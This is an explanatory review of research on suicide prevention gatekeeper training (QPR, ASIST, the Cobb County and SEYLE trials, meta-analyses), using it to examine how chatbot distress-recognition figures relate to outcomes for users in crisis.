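# What Evaluations of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training Teach About Judging AI Distress Recognition

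## Gatekeeper training, AI distress recognition and the chain to user outcomes

Gatekeeper training teaches people to notice when someone may be suicidal, ask about it and guide that person to help. A gatekeeper is anyone in regular contact with people who may be at risk, such as a teacher, a friend, a police officer or a family doctor. The name comes from the idea that gatekeepers can open the gate to services that a suicidal person might never approach alone. Courses last from about an hour to two days.

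Chatbots are now in a similar position, because some users write to them about wanting to die. Distress recognition means that an AI system detects, from what a user writes, that the user may be in psychological crisis. Developers publish figures on how well their systems recognise distress and how well they reply. Evaluators of gatekeeper courses have collected similar figures for decades. In both fields, most of the figures describe the helper, because it is harder to find out what happens to the person in distress.

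### Why gatekeepers exist

Nearly 50,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, and few people with suicidal thoughts report using mental health services, according to *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* (Quinnett, 2023). The psychologist Paul Quinnett created QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), a short and widely used gatekeeper course, so he has a stake in its success. But few dispute the premise that clinics will miss most suicidal people if they wait for them to come in.

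QPR Institute's *QPR Theory Paper* (2019) cites a survey of 32 middle and high schools. From the answers of 60,000 pupils, the researchers estimated that about 3,600 had significant thoughts or plans of suicide. Staff had identified and referred 193 of them, roughly one in twenty. Most staff said pupils talked to them about their thoughts and feelings, but few believed they could identify the signs of suicidality or would know what to do about them.

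Gatekeepers have to recognize risk from what they can see or hear. Studies cited by the QPR Institute found that 50% to 69% of people who die by suicide communicate their thoughts or intent to someone beforehand, though many only hint. The institute also concedes that suicide has no reliable or universal set of warning signs comparable to the chest tightness and sweating that point to a heart attack. Asking does not always reveal suicidal thoughts either. In a study of hospital patients who died by suicide, 78% had denied such thoughts in their last communications.

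### What a trainee learns to do

A QPR course takes one to two hours, in a classroom or online. *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, a programme listing from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC), describes a curriculum that begins with common myths about suicide and examples of warning signs. These signs include talk of death, hopelessness, withdrawal from friends and dramatic mood changes.

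The course then teaches the three steps, which The Athena Forum's *Question Persuade Refer (QPR)* summarises for prevention workers. To *question*, the trainee chooses a suitable time and place, has the details of local services ready, and asks whether the person is thinking of suicide. The course supplies wordings and prepares trainees for the likely answers. To *persuade*, the trainee listens, keeps to the problem the person describes, and asks them to accept help. To *refer*, the trainee goes with the person to a service or gives them names, numbers and addresses. The course also covers what to do if the person refuses. Trainees practise in role-play if time permits and take home a booklet and a wallet card.

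QPR is deliberately limited. SPRC describes it as "a citizen emergency response" and not as treatment, and the QPR Institute leaves it to professionals to assess how great a person's risk is. A gatekeeper only has to ask about a warning sign to clarify it, listen, and try to get the person to someone qualified.

ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training) is a longer course, usually two days, that teaches trainees to assess risk, support someone through a crisis and draw up a safety plan. They do more of the crisis work on the spot than QPR trainees, who mainly connect the person to help.

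### The theory behind the courses

The usual rationale for these courses is the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In the form that gatekeeper researchers use, a trainee's knowledge, attitudes and self-efficacy shape an intention, and the intention shapes behaviour. Self-efficacy here means the trainee's own confidence that he or she can recognise and help a suicidal person. (Ajzen's original model differs a little. It gives knowledge no separate place and includes social norms, a person's sense of what others expect.)

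Before gatekeeper training, a teacher who sees that a pupil has become withdrawn might not connect the change with suicide, might think it none of her business, and might doubt that she could handle the answer if she asked. The training addresses all three. If the theory holds, she leaves more willing to ask and is more likely to do so when such a situation arises.

Evaluators give trainees a questionnaire at the end of the session because it is easy to give, whereas a trainee may not meet a suicidal person for years. SPRC lists five outcomes that improve after QPR: knowledge about suicide, self-efficacy, knowledge of prevention resources, gatekeeper skills, and the spread of the training's content to other people. None of these is an outcome for a suicidal person. The theory of planned behaviour has the same limit, since it predicts whether a teacher will ask a pupil about suicide but not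 what the pupil does next.

A teacher can also know what to do and still fail to do it. The QPR Institute draws on the work of Bibb Latané and John Darley, psychologists who studied why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. A bystander has to make five decisions before helping: notice the situation, interpret it as an emergency, take personal responsibility, decide how to help, and carry out the decision. A quiz can test whether a trainee knows what an emergency looks like, but it is much harder to test in a classroom whether she will feel responsible for dealing with one.

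### Distress recognition in a chatbot

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and later died by suicide. She had not told her therapist, parents or best friend, and in such a case the chatbot is the only possible gatekeeper.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in any one week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. The company put the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent at 0.05%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the October rate for users still held, that would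 be about 1.35 million people a week. No newer rate seems to be public. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), from September, still used the 2025 data for its own estimate of more than a million.

These figures count what people typed rather than how many are suicidal, so someone who hides every sign is left out of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because a small difference in method changes the result a lot when events are this rare. Suppose, for example, that a detector catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about one flag in eight would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger.

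The QPR Institute considers false alarms an acceptable burden for gatekeepers. That is reasonable for a teacher, who risks an awkward conversation, but accepting false alarms in a system with hundreds of millions of users could produce a great many needless alerts.

Detection is the first part of the system. OpenAI writes detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them, and uses the guides to train and test its models. Some risk shows only over time, when an ordinary-looking request follows earlier signs of distress. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret such requests in light of what came before. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious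 safety concern.

Once the system detects distress, its reply should change. ChatGPT is trained to acknowledge the user's feelings, withhold harmful information and steer the user towards help. It also refers users to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI describes these safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and acknowledges that they can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules.

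The system can also pass the conversation to a different model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. A reasoning model spends longer working through the context before it answers. By October 2025 the company was using its router for sensitive conversations, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

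The last part is an alert to another person. If a parent has linked accounts with a teenager and the system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, if the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out. In August 2026 the company added alerts about eating disorders (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

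OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact, who must accept within a week. If an automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person first. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the notification, aiming to do so in under an hour. The notification includes only the general reason and a link to guidance on how to talk about it, with no transcript.

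This kind of alert brings in a human gatekeeper, usually an untrained one, who still has to ask, listen and find help. It also depends on people having set it up. Neither NPR's reporter nor her editor had ever seen a prompt to add a trusted contact. OpenAI told the reporter that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. For the teenage version, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that outsiders do not know how long alerts take to reach parents or how often the system fails to send one. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) covers a report that found such failures.

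### From recognition to outcome

For a human gatekeeper and a chatbot alike, five things have to happen before the effort does the person any good:

1. The helper recognises that the person may be in crisis.
2. The helper acts, by asking, persuading, naming a service or alerting someone.
3. The person takes up the help.
4. The help works.
5. The person fares better.

The QPR Institute has its own five-link chain, modelled on the "Chain of Survival" in emergency cardiac care. It runs from recognising warning signs, through listening and immediate support, to referral and professional treatment. Every link is something a helper or clinician does, and none covers whether the person attends the appointment or is alive a year later. The institute argues that mass training in QPR could save lives as mass training in CPR has done, and it cites survival rates after cardiac arrest of 62% in the Seattle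 area and 10% in Sydney. Cardiac researchers obtained those rates by counting survivors, but the institute's argument relies on assuming a similar effect for QPR.

A user outcome is what happens to the person in distress, that is, whether they get help, have suicidal thoughts, attempt suicide or die. A proxy measure is something evaluators measure in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier or quicker to observe. Getting help, for example, is a user outcome that can also serve as a proxy measure for survival.

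| Measure | What it records | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | What a trainee knows about warning signs and services | Before link 1 |
| Confidence rating | A trainee's self-efficacy | Before links 1 and 2 |
| Compliance rate | Share of an AI system's replies judged to follow its developer's written guide | Link 2, and link 1 indirectly |
| Referral uptake | Whether a person pointed to help goes on to use it | Link 3 |
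| Suicidal thoughts, attempts, deaths | How the person fares | Link 5 |

A quiz score measures knowledge, which comes before the chain begins, since a trainee can know every warning sign and still miss them in a colleague. A confidence rating is no closer to user outcomes because it records only what trainees believe about themselves. A compliance rate is closer. When OpenAI reports that 91% of a model's replies complied in a test on hard suicide and self-harm conversations, graders have assessed what the helper did, which a questionnaire for teachers cannot show. But the rate covers only the text of the replies, not whether anyone called the crisis line.

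The helper has little control over link 4. Quinnett writes that a referral can succeed only if competent professionals are available to treat the person promptly, and that in some communities this care is missing, inadequate or even harmful. He also believes that a gatekeeper's conversation can lower the risk directly, by easing pain and hopelessness and restoring a sense of connection. If he is right, link 2 can affect link 5 without any referral, and a count of referrals would understate what gatekeepers achieve. An AI system's reply might also help or harm the person directly, and a grader who checks the reply against a written guide might miss either effect.

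A large improvement at an early link in the chain can produce a much smaller one at the last, as an invented example shows. Helpers recognise half of 1,000 people at risk and act in 90% of the cases they recognise. Of the people they approach, 30% take up help, and the help works for 40% of those, so 54 people benefit (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4). If training or a better model raises recognition from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, 97 people benefit. That is a real gain, but the 40-point rise in recognition increases the share of people who benefit by only about four percentage points. If nobody took up the help, better recognition would not increase the number who benefit.

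The calculation also assumes that the later percentages stay the same when recognition improves, and they may not. The people whom helpers newly recognise were harder to spot before. Some of them will have been hiding their distress on purpose, and they may be less willing to accept help.

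## What training changes in gatekeepers: knowledge, confidence and behaviour

Most evaluations of gatekeeper training measure outcomes only in the people trained. Six systematic reviews published between 2009 and 2021 cover 61 separate studies, 16 of them on QPR and three on ASIST. Only 10 of the 61 were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the training. Most of the others had weaker designs, such as comparing trainees before and after the course.

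Self-efficacy rose in every study that measured it. Knowledge and skills, which trainees usually rated themselves, improved in all but five. Only 21% to 50% of studies, depending on the review, measured whether trainees went on to help anyone, and their results were mixed. Holmes and colleagues (2021), in the largest of the six reviews (24 studies), found that referrals increased in eight of 11 studies and direct intervention with a suicidal person in six of 11. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* (Mo, Ko and Xin, 2018) also found mixed evidence on behaviour. *Preventing adolescent suicide* (Torok, Calear and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that training teachers and parents changes their behaviour. Teachers identified and referred no more pupils after training, although school counsellors did refer more.

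The evidence for training is also weaker when only the better study designs are counted. *Gatekeeper training for suicidal behaviors* (Yonemoto, Kawashima and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten randomised trials and six other studies. Uncontrolled before-and-after studies gave some support to training. In the randomised trials, the effects were unclear even for knowledge and self-efficacy, and the reviewers rated the quality of every trial as low or unclear. They could not combine the results into one estimate because the trials had measured different things.

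### Pooled effects on knowledge and confidence

Six years later there were enough trials to combine. In *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) pooled 16 randomised trials, nine of them published in 2019 or later. They converted the results to standardised effect sizes because each trial used its own questionnaire.

A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose trained teachers average 14 on a 20-point confidence scale, untrained teachers average 12, and the standard deviation is 2.75. The effect size is (14 − 12) / 2.75, or about 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained teacher is more confident than about 77% of untrained teachers, compared with 50% if the effect were zero. By a common rule of thumb,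 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The pooled effects below compare trained people with controls. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes zero, training may have had no effect.

| Measure | Just after training | 1 to 5 months later | More than 5 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.72 (0.32 to 1.13) | 0.64 (0.22 to 1.06) | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.45) |
| Self-efficacy | 0.73 (0.33 to 1.13) | 0.86 (0.51 to 1.20) | 0.69 (0.04 to 1.34) |
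| Skill | 0.62 (−0.47 to 1.70) | no pooled figure | no pooled figure |
| Behaviour | no pooled figure | 0.07 (−0.27 to 0.40) | 0.15 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

The gain in knowledge shrinks to about a third of its initial size. Liu and colleagues describe self-efficacy as fading too, but the estimate drops only from 0.73 to 0.69, and the range around the later figure is too wide to show whether self-efficacy fell at all. If both estimates are roughly right, six months after the course trainees have forgotten much of what they learned but feel nearly as capable as they did on the day.

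The trials' results also vary considerably. For knowledge, about 90% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so 0.72 is an average over courses and trainees with quite different results.

Publication bias is another worry, since small trials with disappointing results may never be published. Liu and colleagues adjusted for this with trim and fill, a method that estimates how many such trials are missing and adds stand-ins for them. The effect on knowledge fell from 0.72 to 0.13 and the effect on self-efficacy from 0.73 to 0.44, and neither remained statistically significant. However, a separate test found no significant publication bias, and trim and fill is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, so the 0.13 is better treated as a sign that 0.72 may be too high than as the true effect.

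The measured effects of training also depend on what the control group receives. Hill, Picou and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training Program*, gave one group of US college students a gatekeeper course called AS+K?. The other group got a module with facts about suicide, risk factors and crisis services, but no gatekeeper skills. Students who took the course felt more prepared and confident than the control group and held less stigmatising attitudes, but they did not know more and were no more likely to use gatekeeper skills. A leaflet or short lecture might therefore produce much of the knowledge gain that trials find when the control group gets nothing.

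### Intention and behaviour

The theory of planned behaviour places intention between confidence and action. In *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention*, Spafford, McWhirter Boisen and colleagues (2024) combined 43 studies with 21,720 participants to measure how training affects both intention and behaviour. Intention to intervene with a suicidal person rose by 1.03 standard deviations from before the course to just after it, and was still 0.78 higher at short-term follow-up. Actual intervention was 0.33 standard deviations higher than before the course at short-term follow-up and 0.22 higher at long-term follow-up. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee's intention just after the course exceeds that of about 85% of people before it, and the average trainee's behaviour at long-term follow-up exceeds that of about 59%.

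Some of that drop comes from how the effect is calculated. Nearly everyone can rate an intention on a five-point scale, and an hour's course can raise most of those ratings. But how often someone intervenes also depends on how many suicidal people they meet. A school nurse may meet several in a term and a maths teacher none. This variation increases the standard deviation, so even a real improvement in willingness to act produces a small standardised effect. The fall from 1.03 to 0.33 therefore does not mean that two-thirds of trainees fail to carry out their intentions.

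The figures for behaviour may still be too high. Spafford and colleagues measured gains from before to after training, so their figures include the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime. They warn that the low quality of the studies limits what anyone can conclude from them. Liu and colleagues pooled randomised trials, which have control groups, and found an effect on behaviour of 0.07 in the first months and 0.15 later. Both confidence intervals include zero, so these trials alone cannot rule out that training has no effect on behaviour. The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, and a small effect is consistent with both.

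Individual programmes mostly fit this pattern. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* reports lasting gains in knowledge, self-efficacy and attitudes but only small increases in self-reported behaviour. *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program Encompassing Both Student and Teacher Training* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022) reports a more encouraging result from 12 secondary schools in Germany, where trained staff had more conversations with students in need. However, the researchers assigned schools to the conditions in turn rather than at random. Students who attended the programme's workshops did not seek help more often.

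### A trial in 32 schools

The most informative trial of QPR took place in 32 secondary schools in Cobb County, Georgia, a school district with about 100,000 pupils. Wyman, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized trial of a gatekeeper program for suicide prevention*, grouped the schools by level and by the number of pupils referred the year before, then randomly assigned half to receive QPR first. The other half waited and served as the control group.

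Staff in the first group of schools took a 90-minute course, and half of those trained also attended a refresher. The researchers surveyed a random sample of staff before training and about a year later. They enrolled 342 people, most of them teachers, and had usable data for 249.

The slides that Wyman, Brown and colleagues prepared on the trial, *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?*, give these effects after one year:

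| Outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Self-efficacy in the gatekeeper role | 1.22 |
| Self-rated knowledge of suicide prevention | 1.06 |
| Access to clinical resources | 0.99 |
| Knowledge of warning signs and QPR steps | 0.46 |
| Asking students about suicide | 0.23 |
| Other gatekeeper behaviour, such as immediate referral | 0.23 |

The course's effect on staff's self-rated knowledge was more than twice its effect on their scores on questions about warning signs and the QPR steps. An evaluator with only the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how much the course taught.

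The small average effect on asking students about suicide was also uneven. Training did not increase asking for 87% of staff, and more than three-quarters asked no students about suicide during the study. The gain came mainly from staff who already asked students about suicide or distress before the course. Training did not lead staff to ask more students about distress or low mood, and students were no more likely to bring their problems to them.

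The researchers set out to compare two theories of gatekeeper training. In the surveillance model, suicidal students show warning signs, and adults miss them because they do not know what to look for. If so, teaching the signs should help all staff about equally, and a school should train as many adults as possible. In the communication model, which the slides call "engagement", many suicidal students hide their distress, and many visible signs are not specific to suicide. An adult finds out only by talking to the student, so training should mostly help adults whom students already talk to.

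An earlier survey of students in the district gave the communication model some support, because it suggested that the students in most danger were among the least likely to approach an adult at school. Among those who had attempted suicide, 18% said they would talk to a counsellor if overwhelmed, compared with 38% of other students, and 22% believed that a counsellor could help, compared with 47% of other students.

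The results on asking about suicide fit the communication model better. Knowledge and confidence rose most among the staff who were least prepared at the start, but they were not the ones who went on to ask more students about suicide. Training changed support staff's attitudes but not their behaviour. Administrators were an exception and did ask more after training, while counsellors and health staff benefited more than the researchers had expected.

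Wyman and colleagues also looked at which staff reported referring students a year later. Gains in knowledge or attitudes did not predict referrals, but asking students about distress and having relationships in which students confide did. This fits poorly with the theory of planned behaviour, in which knowledge and attitudes are supposed to lead to action. It fits better with the communication model, because a teacher who has few personal conversations with pupils has few chances to use a better list of warning signs.

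The trial relied on staff to report their own behaviour. The district had also run a suicide prevention plan since 1987, so training might achieve more in a place with less prevention work already under way. The researchers did not design the trial to detect a change in suicides, but other studies, such as the European SEYLE trial, tracked pupils' suicide attempts.

### The Dutch online course

Online courses can train far more people. The Dutch suicide prevention foundation 113 offers a free one-hour course based on QPR for people in contact with 12- to 25-year-olds. In *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues (2026) studied 9,182 people who took it. Several of the researchers work for the foundation.

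The trainees included 8,040 people who came through work or study, mostly in health care and education, and 1,142 who came for personal reasons, many of them relatives or friends of a young person with suicidal thoughts. Before and after the course, they answered four questions rating their knowledge and four rating their confidence, with each set scored from 4 to 20.

Self-rated knowledge rose from 11.6 to 16.1 in the professional group and from 9.9 to 15.8 in the personal group. These gains of about two standard deviations are far above the 0.72 that Liu and colleagues found in randomised trials. Confidence rose by 1.27 and 1.46 standard deviations respectively. There was no control group, and trainees rated themselves within minutes of finishing a course meant to make them feel better informed, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the rise was real learning.

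Three months later, the researchers asked trainees to complete another questionnaire. Of the 7,557 people who had answered the one after the course, 913 (12%) responded. These respondents still rated their knowledge and confidence well above their levels before the course. About 40% said they had talked to a young person with suicidal thoughts since the course, and 27% said they had helped one find support.

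Neither knowledge and confidence just after training nor changes in them over the following months predicted who did these things. People who had since taken further suicide prevention training had 1.79 times the odds of having had a conversation and 1.56 times the odds of having helped someone find support. Taking another course may have made them more willing to act, or they may already have been keener or had more contact with young people at risk. Trainees who came for personal reasons were more likely than professionals to have talked to a young person. Many of them probably had a particular person in mind when they signed up.

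This result counts less against training than it may seem. Nearly all trainees scored high after the course, and scores that barely differ can do little to predict differences in behaviour. Von Spreckelsen and colleagues also merged trainees who had met a young person at risk and not acted with trainees who had met nobody at risk, although the questionnaire recorded them separately. Confident trainees who had no chance to act were therefore counted as not acting.

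Other studies do connect confidence with later helping. Kuhlman and colleagues tested the theory of planned behaviour on gatekeepers in 2017 and found that perceived knowledge and self-efficacy were the strongest predictors of behaviour. Nasir, Hides and colleagues (2016), in *The need for a culturally-tailored gatekeeper training intervention program in preventing suicide*, describe an Australian programme that followed up 40 participants after two years. Fifteen had helped someone at risk, and those who were more confident before the workshop and more determined to help were more likely to have done so. This shows that confident people help more often, but training could still raise confidence and change nothing else.

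Trainees' own accounts in the Dutch study were more favourable to the course. Some wrote that they were less afraid of saying the wrong thing and now used the word "suicide" directly. Others described obstacles that a confidence questionnaire would not detect, including long waiting lists for treatment and young people who did not want their parents to know.

### How measurement flatters training

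Self-report is the most obvious problem. People who have just spent an hour learning to help know which answers would make the course look successful, and may also sincerely overrate what they have learned. Randomisation does not remove this bias, because trainees know they have had the training. Liu and colleagues note that researchers could not blind participants to their group in the trials, and recommend objective measures or independent assessors.

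Questionnaires on behaviour share this weakness, and some also count actions that a suicidal person might never notice. In *Evaluation of a brief suicide prevention training program for college campuses*, Zinzow, Thompson and colleagues (2020) found that 76% of participants had engaged in gatekeeper behaviour by follow-up. The large changes were in publicising suicide prevention information and talking informally with students about suicide. These may be worthwhile, but they are much easier than asking someone in distress whether they want to die.

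Before-and-after studies cannot separate the effects of a course from those of other events around the same time. A student suicide, a news story or a new school policy can make staff more alert, and answering a survey about suicide prevention may do so too. Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned social work students to take QPR either immediately or later. *Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students* reports that knowledge, self-efficacy and skills improved more in the trained group, but that referral and gatekeeper behaviours, and willingness to engage with clients at risk, improved in both groups. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have attributed all these improvements to QPR.

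Volunteers cause a different problem, because people who choose to learn about suicide often have a reason to. In a trial of a short video course for people in regular contact with a US veteran, which Liu and colleagues included in their analysis, 77% of participants knew someone who had died by suicide. Random assignment still makes the comparison within such a trial fair, because both groups consist of volunteers. But the result may not apply to teachers whose school requires them to attend. The problem is worse in uncontrolled studies, since motivated volunteers might have helped someone without the training.

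Dropout has a similar effect at the end of a study. Someone who has used the training, or who cares about the subject, has more reason to answer a follow-up email three months later. If that happened in the Dutch study, the 40% who reported a conversation about suicide overstates the rate among all trainees. Those 362 people are 40% of those who answered but only about 5% of the 7,557 who finished the course, so the true share of the whole group could be anywhere from 5% upwards. The researchers saw no difference between responders and others in their earlier scores, but this is only mildly reassuring because those scores did not predict behaviour.

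Ceiling effects can make a course look either less or more effective than it is. A trainee who scores 19 out of 20 before a course has almost no room to improve, so the questionnaire will miss whatever he or she learns. Coohey, Neblett and Knox (2021) point out in *Validation of the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory* that self-report measures used in evaluations of ASIST have tended to miss improvement among trainees who were already skilled. They developed an alternative that presents ten short counselling scenarios, each with three possible responses. On the optional test at the end of the Dutch course, trainees averaged about 9.5 out of 10, but a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish good gatekeepers from people who have just read the right answers. The Dutch trainees also did not take the test beforehand, so the score does not show how much they improved.

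### Trainees tested with actors

A better test of skill is to put a trainee in a room with someone who seems to be suicidal. Cross, Seaburn and colleagues (2011) did this in *Does Practice Make Perfect?* with school staff and parents in an upstate New York school district. Everyone attended a one-hour QPR course with brief added material on depression and bullying. A randomly chosen half then spent another 25 minutes practising in groups of three, taking turns as the adult, the student and an observer. The main analysis covered 147 people and excluded mental health professionals, who already knew most of the content.

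Straight after training and again three months later, each participant talked to a trained actor playing a distressed teenager. The actor followed a script that gave increasingly direct signs of suicidal thinking, so everyone had a clear chance to ask about suicide, persuade the teenager to accept help and make a referral. Raters scored videos of the conversations without knowing which training each participant had received. They gave up to three points for each of five items, two on general communication and three on the QPR steps, for a maximum of 15.

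The practice group averaged 11.9 after training, against 11.1 for the standard course, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations across the study. Most of the advantage was in general communication, such as listening actively and asking clarifying questions. The practice group also tended to ask about suicide more directly, though this difference was weaker, and it had no advantage in persuading or referring.

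Self-efficacy rose by about the same amount in both groups, so people who had practised were measurably more skilled but felt no more capable than those who had not. Three months later, average confidence had risen slightly, from 4.08 to 4.15 in the practice group and from 3.95 to 4.07 in the other, but observed skill had fallen to 11.0 and 10.5 respectively. The largest drop was in asking directly about suicide, where the practice group's average fell from 2.7 to 2.2 out of three. Because of an administrative error, only 67 participants completed the confidence questions, so the study could have missed small differences in confidence.

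This is probably the clearest evidence that confidence is a poor measure of skill. Someone relying on the questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that practice added nothing and that the training's effects largely persisted for three months.

The study does not show that QPR improves skill, because everyone had taken the course and nobody was tested with an actor beforehand. Liu and colleagues' pooled estimate of training's effect on skill is 0.62, but the range around it includes both a moderate harm and a very large benefit. Conversations are also harder to score than quizzes. Cross and colleagues found that raters agreed well on most items but poorly on how persuasive a participant had been.

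Testing with an actor also made the gatekeeper's job easier, because participants knew that they were about to be tested and the actor kept giving clearer hints until the script ran out. In a staff room or at home, the adult has to notice that something is wrong and decide to start the conversation. A high score shows that a trainee can respond well once the situation is obvious. The same caution applies to tests in which graders read a chatbot's replies to messages written to signal distress.

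Better performance with the actors did not lead to more referrals either. People who had practised reported an average of 0.76 referrals over the three months, and the others reported 0.74. Previous experience made a larger difference. People who had already been in contact with a suicidal person or had taken earlier training reported 0.97 referrals, compared with 0.33 among those with neither.

### Trainees who meet no one at risk

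Supporters of training can reasonably attribute these weak results on behaviour to a lack of opportunity. A gatekeeper can act only if someone nearby is suicidal, and many trainees may meet no such person before the study ends. Of the 61 studies in the six reviews, 40 had any follow-up, and most of those followed trainees for six months or less. Similarly, most people who learn CPR do not see a cardiac arrest in the next three months, but this does not mean they failed to learn it.

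Suppose a quarter of trainees meet a suicidal person within three months, and training raises the share who act when this happens from 40% to 60%. Even with this excellent result, the share of all trainees who act would rise only from 10% to 15%. A trial would need almost 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Cross and colleagues had 72 and 75. Most trials of gatekeeper training are far too small to find such an effect, so a result of "no significant difference" is often very weak evidence that training doesn't change behaviour.

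The reply is less convincing for the trial in Georgia. The 32 schools had about 55,000 students, or roughly 1,700 each, and Wyman and colleagues say 6% to 7% of secondary students report a suicide attempt. That is more than 100 students in an average school. Not all of them were in danger during the study, and a given teacher would know only some of them. Still, most staff probably had contact with at least one student at risk over the year, and more than three-quarters never asked anyone about suicide.

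If the main problem is that trainees lack opportunities to act, longer follow-up should help. The reviews by Mo and colleagues and Nasir and colleagues include studies in which trainees were helping people one or two years later. In the meta-analysis by Spafford and colleagues, however, the effect on behaviour was smaller at long-term than at short-term follow-up. That comparison is not decisive, because different studies contributed to the two figures, and a questionnaire about the past six months covers no more opportunities to act after two years than after one.

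Researchers could also ask participants whether they met anyone at risk and analyse only those who did. In the invented example, about 100 such participants in each group would then be enough. But participants who miss the signs will sincerely answer that they met nobody. If training makes people notice more, the trained group will report more encounters, including subtler cases that are harder to act on, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. Researchers cannot tell from a gatekeeper questionnaire whether someone had no chance to help or had one and did not notice it. For that, they need information from the people at risk, such as a survey of pupils in the same schools.

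## Whether training reduces suicide attempts and deaths

A European trial called SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe) surveyed pupils in this way. It enrolled 11,110 pupils, with a median age of 15, from 168 schools in ten EU countries and counted suicide attempts over the following year. Few other evaluations have done so. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* argues against using suicide rates as the key test of a programme because suicide is rare and hard to count accurately.

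### The SEYLE trial

SEYLE was a cluster-randomised trial, which means that chance decided which programme each whole school received. This design suits gatekeeper training because a trained teacher deals with pupils throughout a school, and researchers could not give the benefit of her training to only half of them. There were four groups:

- **QPR** (40 schools, 2,692 pupils): teachers and other staff took the gatekeeper course.
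- **Youth Aware of Mental Health, or YAM** (45 schools, 2,721 pupils): the programme taught the pupils themselves.
- **Professional screening** (43 schools, 2,764 pupils): professionals looked for pupils at risk and referred them.
- **Control** (40 schools, 2,933 pupils): classrooms displayed posters from YAM, but neither staff nor pupils had any training.

The researchers left out of the analysis anyone who had ever attempted suicide, or who had had severe suicidal thoughts in the two weeks before the trial. Every attempt they counted was therefore a pupil's first. After three months, no programme differed significantly from the control group. After 12 months, the results for the two training programmes were as follows:

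| Group | Pupils reporting a first attempt | Odds ratio against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| QPR | 22 of 1,978 (1.11%) | 0.70 (0.39 to 1.25) |
| YAM | 14 (0.70%) | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) |
| Control | 34 of 2,256 (1.51%) | |

The odds of an attempt are the number of pupils who made one divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 0.70 means the odds were 30% lower in QPR schools than in control schools, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

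The QPR result leaves open whether the course prevents suicide attempts. The interval includes 1, which people sometimes take as proof that it does not, but it also includes a large benefit and a serious harm. Without training, about 15 in every 1,000 of these pupils would make a first attempt within a year. With QPR, the number could plausibly be as low as six, a reduction of more than half, or as high as 19, an increase of about a quarter. The best single estimate is about four fewer attempts per 1,000 pupils, but there were only 56 attempts in the two groups together, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

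The result for YAM is stronger. Severe suicidal thoughts were also less common, reported by 15 pupils (0.75%) at 12 months, compared with 31 (1.37%) in the control group (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.27 to 0.92).

There were 14 attempts with YAM, which teaches pupils, and 22 with QPR, which trains staff. From these raw counts, the odds of an attempt were about 37% lower with YAM, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.2, even before allowing for similarities between pupils in the same school. YAM may well be better, but chance could also account for the difference. The trial therefore doesn't show that teaching pupils works and teaching staff does not, because two equally good programmes can produce a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other.

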